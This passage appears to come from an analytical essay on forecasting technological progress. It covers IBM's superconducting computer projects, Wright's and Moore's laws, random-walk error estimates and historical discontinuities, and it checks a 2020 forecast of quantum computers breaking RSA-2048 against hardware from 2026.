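Kurzweil's argument also depends on a new technology being available whenever an old one reaches its limits. But vacuum tubes had not reached their limits when transistors replaced them. The efficiency of tube computers was still doubling every 1.35 years, faster than the long-run average. Transistors replaced tubes because they were better, and they were available because Bell Labs had invented them in 1947, several years before computer makers adopted them. Relays had likewise matured in telephone networks, and tubes in radios, before anyone built computers from them.

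Large markets will keep giving companies a reason to look for successors to existing technology. Whether they find one in time depends on what physics allows and on what other industries have already developed. The end of Dennard scaling was a fair test of whether a successor would arrive in time, because an established method of improvement had stopped working. No new switch was ready, so manufacturers put more silicon processors side by side, and efficiency grew more slowly. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the minimum energy use of conventional chips at around 100 femtojoules per operation and argues that further progress will need fundamentally new devices and materials.

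### IBM's superconducting computers

IBM had tried twice to build a successor in advance. Both projects used superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance at very low temperatures. The first began after Dudley Buck of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented the cryotron in 1955, a switch in which the magnetic field of one wire destroys the superconductivity of another. By the end of 1956, about 100 people were working on the project. An early IBM cryotron memory cell worked in 10 nanoseconds, about 100 times faster than magnetic cores.

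Cryotron circuits proved hard to make, and some cryotrons switched up to 100 times more slowly than IBM had expected. IBM stopped the work in early 1965, when cryotron memory no longer seemed likely to be cheaper or better than magnetic memory. General Electric had already given up. In *Between research and development* (Mody, 2016), one of its engineers recalls realizing that cryotrons had no future once he understood that silicon circuits could form large arrays and worked at room temperature.

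IBM's second attempt used the Josephson junction, in which a very thin insulator separates two superconductors. No voltage appears across the insulator until the current through it exceeds a critical value. A small magnetic field lowers the critical value, so a current in a nearby wire can switch the junction. Juri Matisoo, who built his first junctions at IBM with equipment left over from the cryotron project, demonstrated switching in less than a nanosecond in 1966.

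The junctions also used little power, which mattered as much as their speed. Signals traveling between a computer's parts take up much of each cycle. Packing the parts closer together shortens the travel time but concentrates the heat. Hayakawa (1986), in *Josephson computer technology*, put the power of a Josephson device at a few microwatts, about a thousandth of what a semiconductor device uses, so designers could pack the devices densely even in liquid helium at 4.2 degrees above absolute zero.

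Matisoo told Physics Today in 1978 that he hoped for a 10- to 50-fold gain in system performance. IBM's fastest computer on the market took 58 nanoseconds for its simplest instruction, and he was aiming for a few nanoseconds. In *The Superconducting Computer*, Matisoo (1980) suggested that such a machine might perform a billion elementary operations per second. The programme grew to about 125 people and $20 million a year, and the National Security Agency paid about a quarter of the cost.

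In 1980 IBM asked a team under Emerson Pugh to estimate how far silicon would improve over the next 15 years and whether Josephson circuits could overtake it. The team concluded that a Josephson chip might one day be three to six times as fast as a silicon chip using the same power. It also found that engineers had shrunk silicon circuits further than anyone had hoped without crippling heat. At the end of the year, 12 of the 15 members of a review group voted to cancel the Josephson programme. Joseph Logue, an engineer who voted to continue, thought bad management might be to blame for its problems and was given two years to investigate.

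The project's largest experiment then succeeded. It sent signals along a critical path of the planned computer, through three chips and the connections between them, with a cycle time of 3.7 nanoseconds, almost 16 times faster than the 1978 machine's. But the path had no working cache, the small fast memory that a processor uses constantly, so the engineers had to substitute a wire that delayed the signal by one nanosecond.

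Manufacturing was a serious difficulty but probably not the decisive one. IBM's early junctions used soft lead alloys, which could deform and short-circuit as they cooled and warmed up again, but a production line that used niobium, a much harder metal, met most of its targets by mid-1983. The cache was a bigger problem. It was meant to store about 4,000 bits and deliver them within a nanosecond, and IBM never achieved a robust design. Gallagher and colleagues attribute this to very tight design margins and the fixed size of the magnetic flux quantum, the smallest unit of magnetic flux that a superconducting loop can hold. Because this size is fixed, a memory that stores bits as flux quanta is difficult to shrink.

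The logic circuits were also approaching limits. A junction that had switched on stayed on until the supply current reversed at the end of the cycle. If the current reversed too quickly, the junction sometimes failed to reset, so cycle times below about one nanosecond looked impractical. Thermal noise kept designers from reducing the operating current much below 100 microamperes, so power density would rise as the circuits shrank. Josephson logic lacked an equivalent of Dennard scaling, and even a successful first product might not have started a long trend.

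IBM ended the programme on 23 September 1983. By then it expected the technology to be only about three times as fast as silicon at introduction, with a smaller advantage later. Gallagher and colleagues ranked silicon's financially self-sustaining progress first among the reasons for the decision. Mody found that project veterans agree IBM was right to cancel it but still disagree about whether the main cause was the memory, the failures to reset or silicon's progress.

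Later work in Japan helps to separate these causes. In 1988 Fujitsu demonstrated a Josephson memory of the size IBM had wanted, but by then IBM had a slightly larger silicon cache chip that responded in under a nanosecond at room temperature. Solving the memory problem five years later was therefore not enough. Silicon also progressed through changes of design. The bipolar transistors that IBM had compared with Josephson junctions reached their own power limits about a decade later, and IBM switched to another type of silicon transistor.

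### The moving target

A new technology has to beat the product that will be on sale when it arrives. Suppose it is A times better than today's product and will reach the market in L years, while the established technology doubles every T years. If the new design does not improve in the meantime, its advantage at launch is

A / 2^(L/T).

If a new device is ten times better than its rival today but ten years from market, and the rival's performance doubles every two years, the new device will be worse at launch. The rival will have improved 32-fold after five doublings, leaving the new device with 10/32, or about 0.31, of its performance. To be ten times better at launch, the new device would have to be 320 times better than today's product. A tenfold lead lasts only 6.6 years against such a rival.

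The result depends heavily on how fast the rival improves.

| Rival's doubling time | Example of such a rate | Rival's gain in 10 years | Launch advantage of a device 10 times better today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 years | Energy efficiency, 1946 to 2009 | 83-fold | 0.12 |
| 2 years | The worked example | 32-fold | 0.31 |
| 2.29 years | Supercomputer efficiency, 2008 to 2023 | 21-fold | 0.48 |
| 3 years | Gelsinger's estimate for transistor counts | 10-fold | 1.0 |

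Silicon's slowdown therefore improves the odds for new technologies. Even at the slowest of these rates, though, a technology with a tenfold lead today that takes ten years to reach the market would only match silicon when it arrived. It could keep its whole lead by improving as fast as silicon during development, but its developers would have to fund that improvement before they had any sales.

IBM's researchers understood the problem. In the 1978 article that reported Matisoo's hopes, project leader Wilhelm Anacker expected semiconductor computers to have more difficulty because of heat, but he underestimated how long silicon engineers could keep it under control. Specialists who understand the prospects of a new technology may still misjudge those of a competing one.

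Gallium arsenide, a semiconductor in which electrons move faster than in silicon, also competed with silicon. IBM included it in the 1983 comparison that preceded the cancellation of its Josephson computer project, and in 1986 Hayakawa still listed it as a candidate to replace silicon. It found lasting uses in radio and optical components but did not displace silicon from mainstream processors. Rolf Landauer, an IBM physicist known for his scepticism about new kinds of computer, later listed magnetic bubble storage and Josephson logic among the proposals that had deserved a real examination before companies discarded them.

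### The same test for photonic processors

Photonic processors use light for part of a computation, typically multiplying large tables of numbers. Kurzweil already listed optical computing as a successor in 2001, while Landauer was skeptical of it. A fast optical component is weak evidence for either view. IBM's Josephson gates could switch in 13 trillionths of a second, comparable to silicon chips made more than 20 years later, but the computer still failed for lack of a memory.

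The electronic parts of a photonic machine limit its gains in a similar way. Suppose that multiplication takes 80 percent of a task's energy and that doing it with light is ten times more efficient. The optical part then uses 8 percent of the original energy and everything else still uses 20 percent, so the whole machine is only 3.6 times more efficient. If electronic machines double their efficiency every 2.29 years, they catch up in a little over four years.

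A forecaster cannot estimate a doubling time from a single demonstration of a photonic processor, which gives only a starting level. Estimating a trend would require several generations of complete machines running the same task at the same precision, with the energy for lasers, memory and conversion between light and electronic signals included. Records for speed, delay and number of optical components do not form such a series when each comes from a different design. Without such a series, forecasters have to borrow a growth rate from silicon or guess one.

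## How well trend forecasts have predicted past technologies

When a technology has a price record, forecasters can test how far to trust its trend by hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only the data available up to a past year and comparing it with what happened next. By repeating the test for many technologies and starting years, they can score thousands of forecasts without waiting decades.

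### Six laws and 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did this for 62 technologies, including transistors, solar cells, aluminium and beer, with 10 to 39 years of annual data for each. They measured progress by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit and compared six laws from the literature. Under the generalized Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time:

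y = B × e^(−mt),

where y is the unit cost in year t, and B and m are constants that differ between technologies. Theodore Wright proposed the main alternative in 1936 after studying aircraft production. Under Wright's law, cost depends on cumulative production x, the number of units made so far:

y = B × x^(−w).

Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies a technology's cost by 2^(−w), where the exponent w varies by technology. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated w at 0.38 for solar modules and 0.85 for transistors, so a doubling cut module costs by 23 percent and transistor costs by about 44 percent.

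| Law | Cost depends on | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production a year earlier | Similar |
| Moore, generalized | Time | Slightly worse, mainly at long horizons |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and cumulative production | Worse at long horizons |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Large, inconsistent errors |

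Nordhaus's law fitted past data well but forecast poorly, which is the usual sign that a formula has too many parameters for the data.

Nagy and colleagues scored each forecast by its logarithmic error, the difference between the logarithms of the actual and predicted costs. In base 10, an error of 0.3 means the forecast was off by a factor of two. Across 37,745 errors, the square root of the error started at 0.16 to 0.19, depending on the law, and grew by about 0.025 for each year of the forecast horizon. The researchers describe this as growth of 2.5 percent a year, but the error in the cost itself grows faster. The typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.1 after one year, 1.5 after ten years and nearly three after 20.

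Those results are respectable for formulas that include no engineering knowledge. But forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, so choosing the best law helps a forecaster little compared with knowing whether the technology improves steadily.

### Sahal's identity

Wright's law ties progress to manufacturers' practice and Moore's law ties it only to time, so it is odd that they predict almost equally well. Devendra Sahal had explained why in 1979. Suppose that cumulative production also grows exponentially, at rate g:

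x = A × e^(gt).

Solving this for t and putting the result into Moore's law gives

y = B × (x/A)^(−m/g),

which is Wright's law with w = m/g. If both production and cost follow exponentials, anyone who sees one law in the data will also see the other.

The identity holds closely in practice. In the data of Lafond and colleagues, the logarithm of transistor cost fell by 0.498 a year while the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.582. The ratio of these rates is 0.86, close to the exponent of 0.85 they measured directly from cost and cumulative production. For solar modules, the ratio and the measured exponent are both 0.38. The match can hold even when annual production is quite erratic, because cumulative production smooths out yearly variation.

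They also compared the two laws again on 51 technologies. In the vast majority of cases, the two laws' errors had the same sign and a similar size. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate overall, even though the test supplied it with the true future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess. *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve* (Alberth, 2008) had earlier found Wright's law far better than a time trend, but the larger datasets don't support that finding.

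The choice between Wright's law and Moore's law matters a great deal for a technology with almost no production, though it hardly matters for a product that sells in growing numbers. If a machine has the solar figures, m = 0.121 and w = 0.38, and makers add one a year to an existing ten, the total doubles in ten years. Wright's law then predicts a 23 percent fall in cost, while Moore's law predicts a 70 percent fall. The two predictions would agree only if makers built about 230 machines in that time.

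We can't tell from past data which forecast to believe. A test would need many technologies whose production did not grow exponentially, and Nagy and colleagues had none. Some evidence favors the forecast based on time. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Funk and Magee, who found large improvements in technologies before many units had been produced, presumably because of research. This is encouraging for quantum computing, where nearly all progress has come from research, as long as the funding continues.

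Even the amount of experience, measured as cumulative production, is uncertain for a young technology. Production records rarely go back to the first unit, so Lafond and colleagues had to estimate earlier output by assuming steady growth. Errors in that estimate matter little after millions of transistors have been made, but when only a dozen machines exist, whether forecasters count laboratory prototypes can change the number of doublings and therefore the forecast.

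### Progress as a random walk

A forecaster with one short series needs to know how wrong the forecast is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for this by treating progress as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock:

log y(t) = log y(t−1) + μ + shock.

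The standard deviation of the shocks, K, measures how volatile the technology is. In a random walk, the effect of a bad year is permanent and later progress starts from a higher cost, whereas in a conventional trend model the cost returns to the trend line.

The forecaster estimates the drift from m past yearly changes and extends it τ years from the latest value. Two things go wrong. New shocks accumulate, and since each adds K² to the variance, τ of them add K²τ. The estimated drift is also slightly off. Its variance is K²/m, and because the forecaster multiplies the drift by τ, this error contributes K²τ²/m. Together,

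error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The second term grows with the square of the horizon, so it exceeds the first once the forecast horizon is longer than the period the data cover. For a 20-year forecast from 40 observations, the bracket is 20 + 400/40 = 30, and the typical error is √30 × K, or about 5.5K. With five observations, the bracket is 20 + 400/5 = 100, and the typical error is 10K. A ten-year forecast from five observations also gives 30, so it is as uncertain as a 20-year forecast from 40.

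Because K is in logarithms, the difference between 5.5K and 10K is larger than it looks.

| Technology | K | Typical error factor, 20 years ahead, 40 observations | The same with 5 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 0.15 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Transistors | 0.24 | 3.7 | 11 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 0.38 | 8 | 45 |

Fast-improving technologies also tend to be volatile. Farmer and Lafond's fitted line gives a volatility, K, of about 0.55 for a technology whose cost halves every year. A ten-year forecast from five observations would be for a thousandfold drop in cost, with a typical error of a factor of 20 in either direction.

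Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only six years of data. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The results are strong evidence against the simple version of the formula, which assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last. Better-than-average years tended to follow one another, and runs of good or bad years move a cost further from its trend. Short series also give a poor estimate of K. Farmer and Lafond's corrections for both problems raise the typical error in the 20-year example from 5.5K to about 7.6K with 40 observations, and from 10K to roughly 18K with five, although their formula is only approximate for so short a series.

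The average yearly change over a period depends only on the first and last values, so in a short series the choice of starting point can decide the result. Google's qubit counts showed no net growth from 2018 to 2022, but from 2019 to 2022 they grew by about 11 percent a year.

Using more past data improved forecasts as much as the theory predicts. Forecasts kept improving as the window of data grew to 16 years, about the longest most of the series allowed, which suggests that the underlying rates were fairly stable. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no clear bias. Beyond that, progress tended to be a little slower than forecast, though few series were long enough to check.

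### A solar forecast for 2020

One weakness of hindcasts is that their designers already know the outcome. Nagy and colleagues also made a real forecast. Using data from 1977 to 2009 and the generalized Moore's law, they predicted that electricity from residential solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. The range shows the expected size of the error and is not a confidence interval.

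The forecasts almost exactly match the worldwide average of 5.7 cents for large solar farms, given in *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2020* from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). But large farms produce cheaper power than rooftops do. For residential systems in Australia, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States, the report gives costs from 5.5 to 23.6 cents.

Residential solar power in the US is probably the fairest comparison. Our World in Data's *Cost of generating electricity (new capacity) using photovoltaic cells in the US* (2026) gives solar costs in 2005 dollars and credits the series partly to Nagy and colleagues. The US energy department had set a 2020 target of 10 cents for residential solar power without subsidies. *Documenting a Decade of Cost Declines for PV Systems*, from the government's renewable energy laboratory (NLR), reports that costs had come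 93 percent of the way to that target by early 2020. If costs in 2010 were within IRENA's range of 30 to 46 cents, they had fallen to about 12 cents, or roughly 9 cents in 2005 dollars. The forecast was therefore too optimistic by a factor of about 1.5, but the outcome was inside its range. This is weak evidence for the method, because the range was wide and this is only one case.

The costs of different parts of a solar power system fell at different rates. Feldman, Ramasamy and colleagues (2021), in *U.S. Solar Photovoltaic System and Energy Storage Cost Benchmark*, found that module prices fell by 85 percent between 2010 and 2020, while the cost of a complete residential system fell by 64 percent. The costs of labour, permits and installers' overheads fell more slowly than hardware prices. A forecast that applied the trend in module prices to the whole system would have greatly overestimated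 the fall in its cost.

### Trends against experts

An alternative to extrapolating a trend is to ask experts on the technology. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested both approaches on six energy technologies, checking forecasts made from various past years against the costs observed in 2019. The central forecasts from Wright's and Moore's laws were closer to the observed costs than the experts' were, and their ranges contained those costs more often. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the two laws did.

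Nearly all the forecasts, from both experts and formulas, underestimated progress. Meng and colleagues think this is probably because policy and market forces changed the whole energy sector. If so, the six technologies are not independent tests, since the same forces probably made several of them cheaper at once. Forecasts do not always underestimate progress. Farmer and Lafond found that their long-range forecasts were slightly too optimistic, and they mention that forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

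Adding market information to a trend does not always improve forecasts. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) compares two models using 2,393 predictions, covering 2005 to 2023, of whether the best available level of some capability would advance in a given year. In most years, a model with four measures of the frontier's history ranked the cases better than one that also used 20 indicators of the products on sale. The larger model was also overconfident when it gave an advance a high probability. Nordhaus's law had failed in a similar way.

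### Technologies that never reached the databases

All these tests are biased towards successful technologies. Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if it had at least ten consecutive years of data on production and on either cost or price, in a unit whose meaning stayed the same. IBM's cryotrons and Josephson computers never went on sale, so they could not have qualified. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their data series come from published experience curves and are not a representative sample.

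Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the full record, including crude oil and nuclear power, whose cost had risen. This was reasonable because they wanted to study technologies that improve. But someone forecasting a new technology doesn't have its full record and can't know which group it will belong to.

The error formula therefore describes how far a product is likely to stray from its trend if it reaches the market and keeps improving. Like Kurzweil's chart of famous machines, it leaves out the chance that a new technology won't do both, so a forecast based on the formula alone will be too confident.

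The sample also includes little computing hardware. Of the 53 remaining technologies, 39 were chemicals or metals and only four were hardware: transistors, DRAM, hard disks and laser diodes. Nearly all the series are costs or prices, but Sevilla and Riedel's 2020 quantum forecast, which cites this work, applies the idea to qubit counts and error rates.

### When trends jump

A random walk consists of many small steps, but technologies sometimes improve abruptly. To learn whether AI might do so, the research group AI Impacts looked for such cases in the history of other technologies. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a quantity had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, which is a 95-year discontinuity.

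In an investigation of 38 past trends, 12 (32 percent) clearly departed from a well-established pattern at least once by jumping ahead by 100 years or more of progress at the previous rate. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), which counts 37 trends, traces the large, clear jumps to ten events. In 1945, for example, nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, while over the previous thousand years or so explosives had gone from about half the power of TNT to twice its power.

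The 32 percent is roughly an upper limit, because AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count, classifies 12 of 50 technologies as having had a big jump, by looser standards. The size of some jumps also depends on the assumed curve. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes grew exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they followed the steeper curve that fits the naval data better.

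Measuring jumps in years also makes them rarer in fast-moving fields. If a technology doubles in performance every two years, a 100-year jump would take 50 doublings, or about a quadrillion-fold improvement. Even a ten-year jump, the smallest that AI Impacts counted, would be a 32-fold improvement. A hardware forecast can therefore be badly wrong without any jump large enough to count as a discontinuity. But some trends stayed smooth through big changes of technology. The product of bandwidth and distance in telecommunications had no jump of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015, although optical fibre replaced copper cable during that time.

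Some jumps happen when a technology crosses a threshold, and Grace thinks a careful observer could have predicted at least one of them. Aeroplanes were getting faster long before 1919, but they could not cross the Atlantic until their range reached about 1,600 miles. The record for crossing speed then rose about fourfold at once. Similarly, intercontinental missiles had to be very fast to cover the distance at all, so anyone following rocket speeds could have predicted the jump. The error threshold in quantum computing could cause a similar jump in the number of logical qubits, which a forecaster could predict only by tracking gate error rates.

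A jump may also start a faster trend. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. The discovery of a new superconductor in 1987 raised it by as much as 140 years of progress at that rate, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Farmer and Lafond did not model changes of trend, but their data contain several, so the errors they measured already include the effect of these changes. They concluded that such changes were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless, at least among the technologies in their sample.

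### Forecasts without a price series

*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) describes how researchers have kept refining these statistical models, but the models still need a series of past data to fit. For technologies without one, a newer method is to ask experts questions they are better at answering. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues had experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation has to be customised. They then took a range of learning rates from older technologies with similar ratings. For solar cells, onshore wind and concentrating solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with the actual costs by 83 to 100 percent. This is promising, but all three technologies were commercial successes.

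Forecasters who borrow a learning rate from another technology must still decide whose production counts as experience. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that split water to make hydrogen, finds that defensible models with the same learning rate can give materially different cost projections, depending on whether they assume that makers of one design, or in one region, learn from the output of the others. This problem is severe in quantum computing, because its makers use such different kinds of qubit that adding up their output would overstate how much any of them has learned.

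## The 2020 forecast of quantum computing and its record so far

Quantum computers have no long price history, but their makers have published qubit counts and error rates since the early 2000s. In 2020 Sevilla and Riedel extrapolated these figures to estimate when a quantum computer could break RSA-2048, a common encryption scheme that relies on the difficulty of factoring a number with 2,048 binary digits. Nearly all earlier predictions had come from experts' judgement, and Sevilla and Riedel presented their forecast as a first attempt to add data. Enough new machines have appeared since then to check the early part of the forecast.

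### One index from two measurements

Sevilla and Riedel collected data on 52 systems that appeared between 2003 and the first half of 2020, with qubit counts for all of them and two-qubit gate error rates for 40. Their sources included journal articles and company announcements, and they warn that researchers may report only the figures they are trying to improve.

Neither the number of physical qubits nor their error rate measures progress on its own, so the 2020 forecast combines the two in an index called generalized logical qubits, which estimates how many logical qubits a machine could support with the surface code. The index allows fractions, so a machine with a tenth of the physical qubits it would need for one logical qubit scores 0.1.

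The formula follows from two properties of the surface code. The logical error rate q depends on the gate error rate p, the threshold p₀ (about 1 percent) and the code distance d:

q = √10 × p × (p/p₀)^((d−1)/2).

A logical qubit with code distance d needs (2d − 1)² physical qubits. Solving the first equation for d and substituting gives R, the number of physical qubits per logical qubit:

R = [4 × log(√10 × p/q) / log(p₀/p) + 1]².

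The index is the number of physical qubits divided by R. Sevilla and Riedel set q at 10⁻¹⁸, so a machine could typically run 10¹⁸ logical gates before one failed.

At a gate error rate of 0.1 percent, the base-10 logarithm in the numerator is 15.5 and the one in the denominator is 1. R is then (4 × 15.5 + 1)² = 63², or about 3,970 physical qubits per logical qubit. The estimate for the attack on RSA-2048 uses a published method that factors an n-bit number with 2(n + 2) logical qubits. That comes to 4,100 logical qubits, or about 16 million physical ones.

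| Gate error rate | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Physical qubits for 4,100 logical qubits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 460,000 | 1.9 billion |
| 0.4% | 26,500 | 109 million |
| 0.2% | 8,360 | 34 million |
| 0.1% | 3,970 | 16 million |
| 0.05% | 2,280 | 9 million |

Near the threshold, reducing the gate error rate raises the index far more than adding qubits does. Halving the error rate from 0.8 to 0.4 percent multiplies the index by 17, while doubling the number of qubits only doubles it. Around 0.1 percent, halving the error rate multiplies the index by only 1.7, so doubling the number of qubits helps slightly more.

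### Fitting the record-setters

The forecast covers only superconducting machines, which Sevilla and Riedel considered the most promising type and for which they had the most data: 39 points from 2007 to 2020. They could not simply extend the index itself. Only 12 systems had error rates low enough for the index to have a value, and these were close to the threshold, where a small change in the error rate moves the index a long way. Instead, they extrapolated qubit counts and error rates separately and combined the results. They repeated the following steps 1,000 times:

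1. Draw 39 data points at random from the 39, allowing repeats, so that some machines drop out and others appear more than once.
2. Keep the machines that set a new record for qubit count and, separately, those that set a new record for error rate.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of each set of records against time.
4. Extend both lines and put their values into the index formula.
5. Find the date on which the index passes 4,100.

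This resampling, called bootstrapping, shows how much a forecast depends on which machines happen to be in the data. The spread of the 1,000 dates gives the forecast's range.

The second step discards most of the data. A typical run kept 11 records for qubit count and six for error rate, so the forecast extrapolates error rates up to 38 years from about six observations.

The model put the first milestone, an index of 1, between early 2026 and early 2033 with 90 percent confidence, with a median of early 2030. For breaking RSA-2048, the range was mid-2039 to mid-2058, with a median of early 2050. The abstract reports less than 5 percent confidence that the first milestone will come before 2026, but the paper's conclusion gives the year as 2024. The main results agree with the abstract, so 2024 is probably a mistake.

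These dates imply fast growth. The best machine of 2019 scored 0.0063, so the index would have to double about every year and a half to reach 1 by early 2030, and then double 12 more times in the next 20 years. Even so, the model's forecast was more pessimistic than those of many experts. In a 2019 survey cited by Sevilla and Riedel, half the experts thought a quantum computer would likely be able to break RSA-2048 by 2035.

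### Reasons to expect slower progress

Sevilla and Riedel regard their model as a soft upper limit on the speed of progress. It follows the best machines, which were far ahead of the rest. Their fit to all types of hardware puts a typical 2020 system at about nine qubits and a 2 percent error rate, which is too high for the index to apply. The model also pairs the highest qubit count with the lowest error rate, even when they come from different machines.

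The index also doesn't account for how the qubits are connected. A warehouse of separate two-qubit devices would count as one huge computer, although it could not run any large computation. The index is reasonable only if connections improve roughly as fast as the other two measures, which the forecast assumes they will.

There is some evidence that makers have to choose between more qubits and lower error rates. Among the 40 systems with figures for both, those with more qubits tended to have higher error rates than others of the same date, with 98.8 percent confidence that the relation is real. That confidence fell to 84.5 percent among superconducting machines alone, so the relation may come from mixing different kinds of hardware.

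The most doubtful assumption is that gate errors will keep falling exponentially. Sevilla and Riedel know of no fundamental barrier to adding qubits once machines are below the threshold, but they expect strongly diminishing returns from perfecting a single gate. Developers also have more incentive to add qubits than to improve gates when error rates are low, because extra qubits then raise the index more. Adding qubits is difficult too. Superconducting qubits have used separate control channels but may have to share them in a very large machine, which nobody had tried by 2020.

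All of this suggests later dates than the model gives, but the choice of starting year could make the forecast dates too late. Dropping the data from before 2014, which left 33 of the 39 points, moved the dates much earlier, especially at the fast end of the range. There is a good case for leaving out the older devices, because superconducting machines with more than two qubits appeared only in 2014. Progress may have sped up, or the difference may be noise. Either way, the forecast cannot be very precise if removing six points changes it so much.

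The range is probably also too narrow. Sevilla and Riedel ignored the scatter of the records around the fitted lines because it added little to the uncertainty from resampling. Ignoring it is reasonable if progress always returns to its trend line, but not if progress follows Farmer and Lafond's random walk. Under the basic random-walk formula, a 30-year forecast from 13 years of data has a typical error of about ten times the yearly volatility. Sevilla and Riedel wanted to use the random-walk model, but they had too few index values and nobody had extended the model to two related measures.

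The forecasters tested their model by fitting it to data up to 2015, 2016, 2017 and 2018 in turn and predicting the record index for each later year up to 2019. They report that the actual value fell outside the 90 percent interval for one of the ten predictions, as one would expect from a well-calibrated model, but by the figures in their table all ten values were inside their intervals. Either result is weak evidence for a forecast that runs to the 2050s, because the ten predictions cover only four outcomes and none is for more than four years ahead. The intervals are also very wide. With data up to 2015, the interval for the 2019 record ran from 0.0000004 to 0.16.

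Sevilla and Riedel also sketch a forecast that starts from silicon. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. Ordinary chips still use far more than this, but if they approach it, designers will have to make computation reversible, so that it erases almost nothing. Quantum computation must be reversible too. They therefore suggest that the date when ordinary computers become reversible hints at when quantum computers will be available, and a quick look at the literature pointed to the mid-2030s. This use of silicon's trend is unusual because it doesn't assume that qubits will improve like transistors. But the date relies partly on a chart from 2012, and Koomey's figures show that energy efficiency has improved more slowly since 2000 than before.

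### The score at the end of 2026

The first milestone can now be checked. IBM's Nighthawk r2 has 120 qubits. IBM also plans a 520-qubit Nighthawk r3 and wants to link two of them in 2027, according to Gibson (2026), in *IBM’s Quantum Nighthawk adds speed and quality*. Quantinuum's Helios has 98 trapped ions, according to Vicinanza (2026), in *Why this 98-qubit quantum computer is a big deal*. The table below assumes a gate error rate of 0.1 percent for these machines. The other rows use the best values for each type of hardware that Le Régent (2025), in *Awesome Quantum Computing Experiments*, found in a survey of published experiments.

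| Hardware | Physical qubits | Gate error rate | Generalized logical qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helios | 98 | 0.1% (assumed) | 0.02 |
| Nighthawk r2 | 120 | 0.1% (assumed) | 0.03 |
| Two linked Nighthawk r3 chips, planned for 2027 | 1,040 | 0.1% (assumed) | 0.26 |
| Superconducting records in the survey | 127 | 0.3% | 0.008 |
| Trapped-ion records in the survey | 100 | 0.03% | 0.06 |
| Neutral-atom records in the survey | 6,100 | 0.2% | 0.73 |

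Nothing in the table reaches 1. The last three rows are overestimates, because they combine the record qubit count with the record error rate, which come from different experiments. For example, the array of 6,100 neutral atoms ran no computation.

By this measure, superconducting hardware is behind the median forecast. Growth at a steady rate from 0.0063 in 2019 to 1 in early 2030 would pass about 0.2 by the end of 2026, but Nighthawk r2 scores 0.03. Even a more favourable pairing allowed by the forecast's method, such as the 433 qubits of IBM's 2022 chip with an error rate of 0.1 percent, gives only 0.11. If IBM links its two larger chips on schedule and keeps errors near 0.1 percent, it will close most of the gap, since steady growth would reach about 0.37 at the end of 2027.

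The forecast put the probability that the index would reach 1 before 2026 at less than 5 percent, and the index did not reach 1 by then. This was an easy test, because any more pessimistic forecast would also have passed.

### What counts as proof of concept

Sevilla and Riedel call the first milestone "proof-of-concept" fault-tolerant computation, which in the ordinary sense of those words has already happened. *Blueprint for DOE Quantum Supercomputing* (Bennink, Blume-Kohout et al., 2026), a plan for the US Department of Energy, dates the first tiny end-to-end fault-tolerant computations to 2024 and 2025, using criteria that the physicist Daniel Gottesman proposed in 2016. According to Le Régent's summary of those criteria, the smallest suitable code needs only five physical qubits, while the index requires nearly 4,000 at an error rate of 0.1 percent.

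These first computations ran on trapped ions and neutral atoms, so they don't strictly refute the forecast, which was about superconducting hardware. But in one passage Sevilla and Riedel describe the same milestone as proof-of-concept quantum error correction. Google had demonstrated that on a superconducting chip by early 2025, when it published an experiment in which a larger code lowered the logical error rate. The forecast was therefore wrong if the abstract is read more loosely, to mean that nobody would show working error correction before 2026.

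The difference comes from the target error rate of 10⁻¹⁸. *A Colorado machine logged five mistakes across one million operations this fall* (Rojas, 2026) gives the record for logical operations as five errors per million, five trillion times the target. The number of physical qubits grows with the square of the target's logarithm, and the effect on the first milestone is large. Sevilla and Riedel thought the exact target unimportant because the results depend on it only logarithmically.

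With gate errors of 0.1 percent, a target of one logical error per million operations requires 225 physical qubits per logical qubit instead of 3,970. This 18-fold reduction equals about six years of progress at the forecast's pace and would move the median date for the first milestone from 2030 to about 2024. *Mind the gaps* estimates roughly 1,000 physical qubits per logical qubit, which lies between the two figures and corresponds to a target error rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ in the formula.

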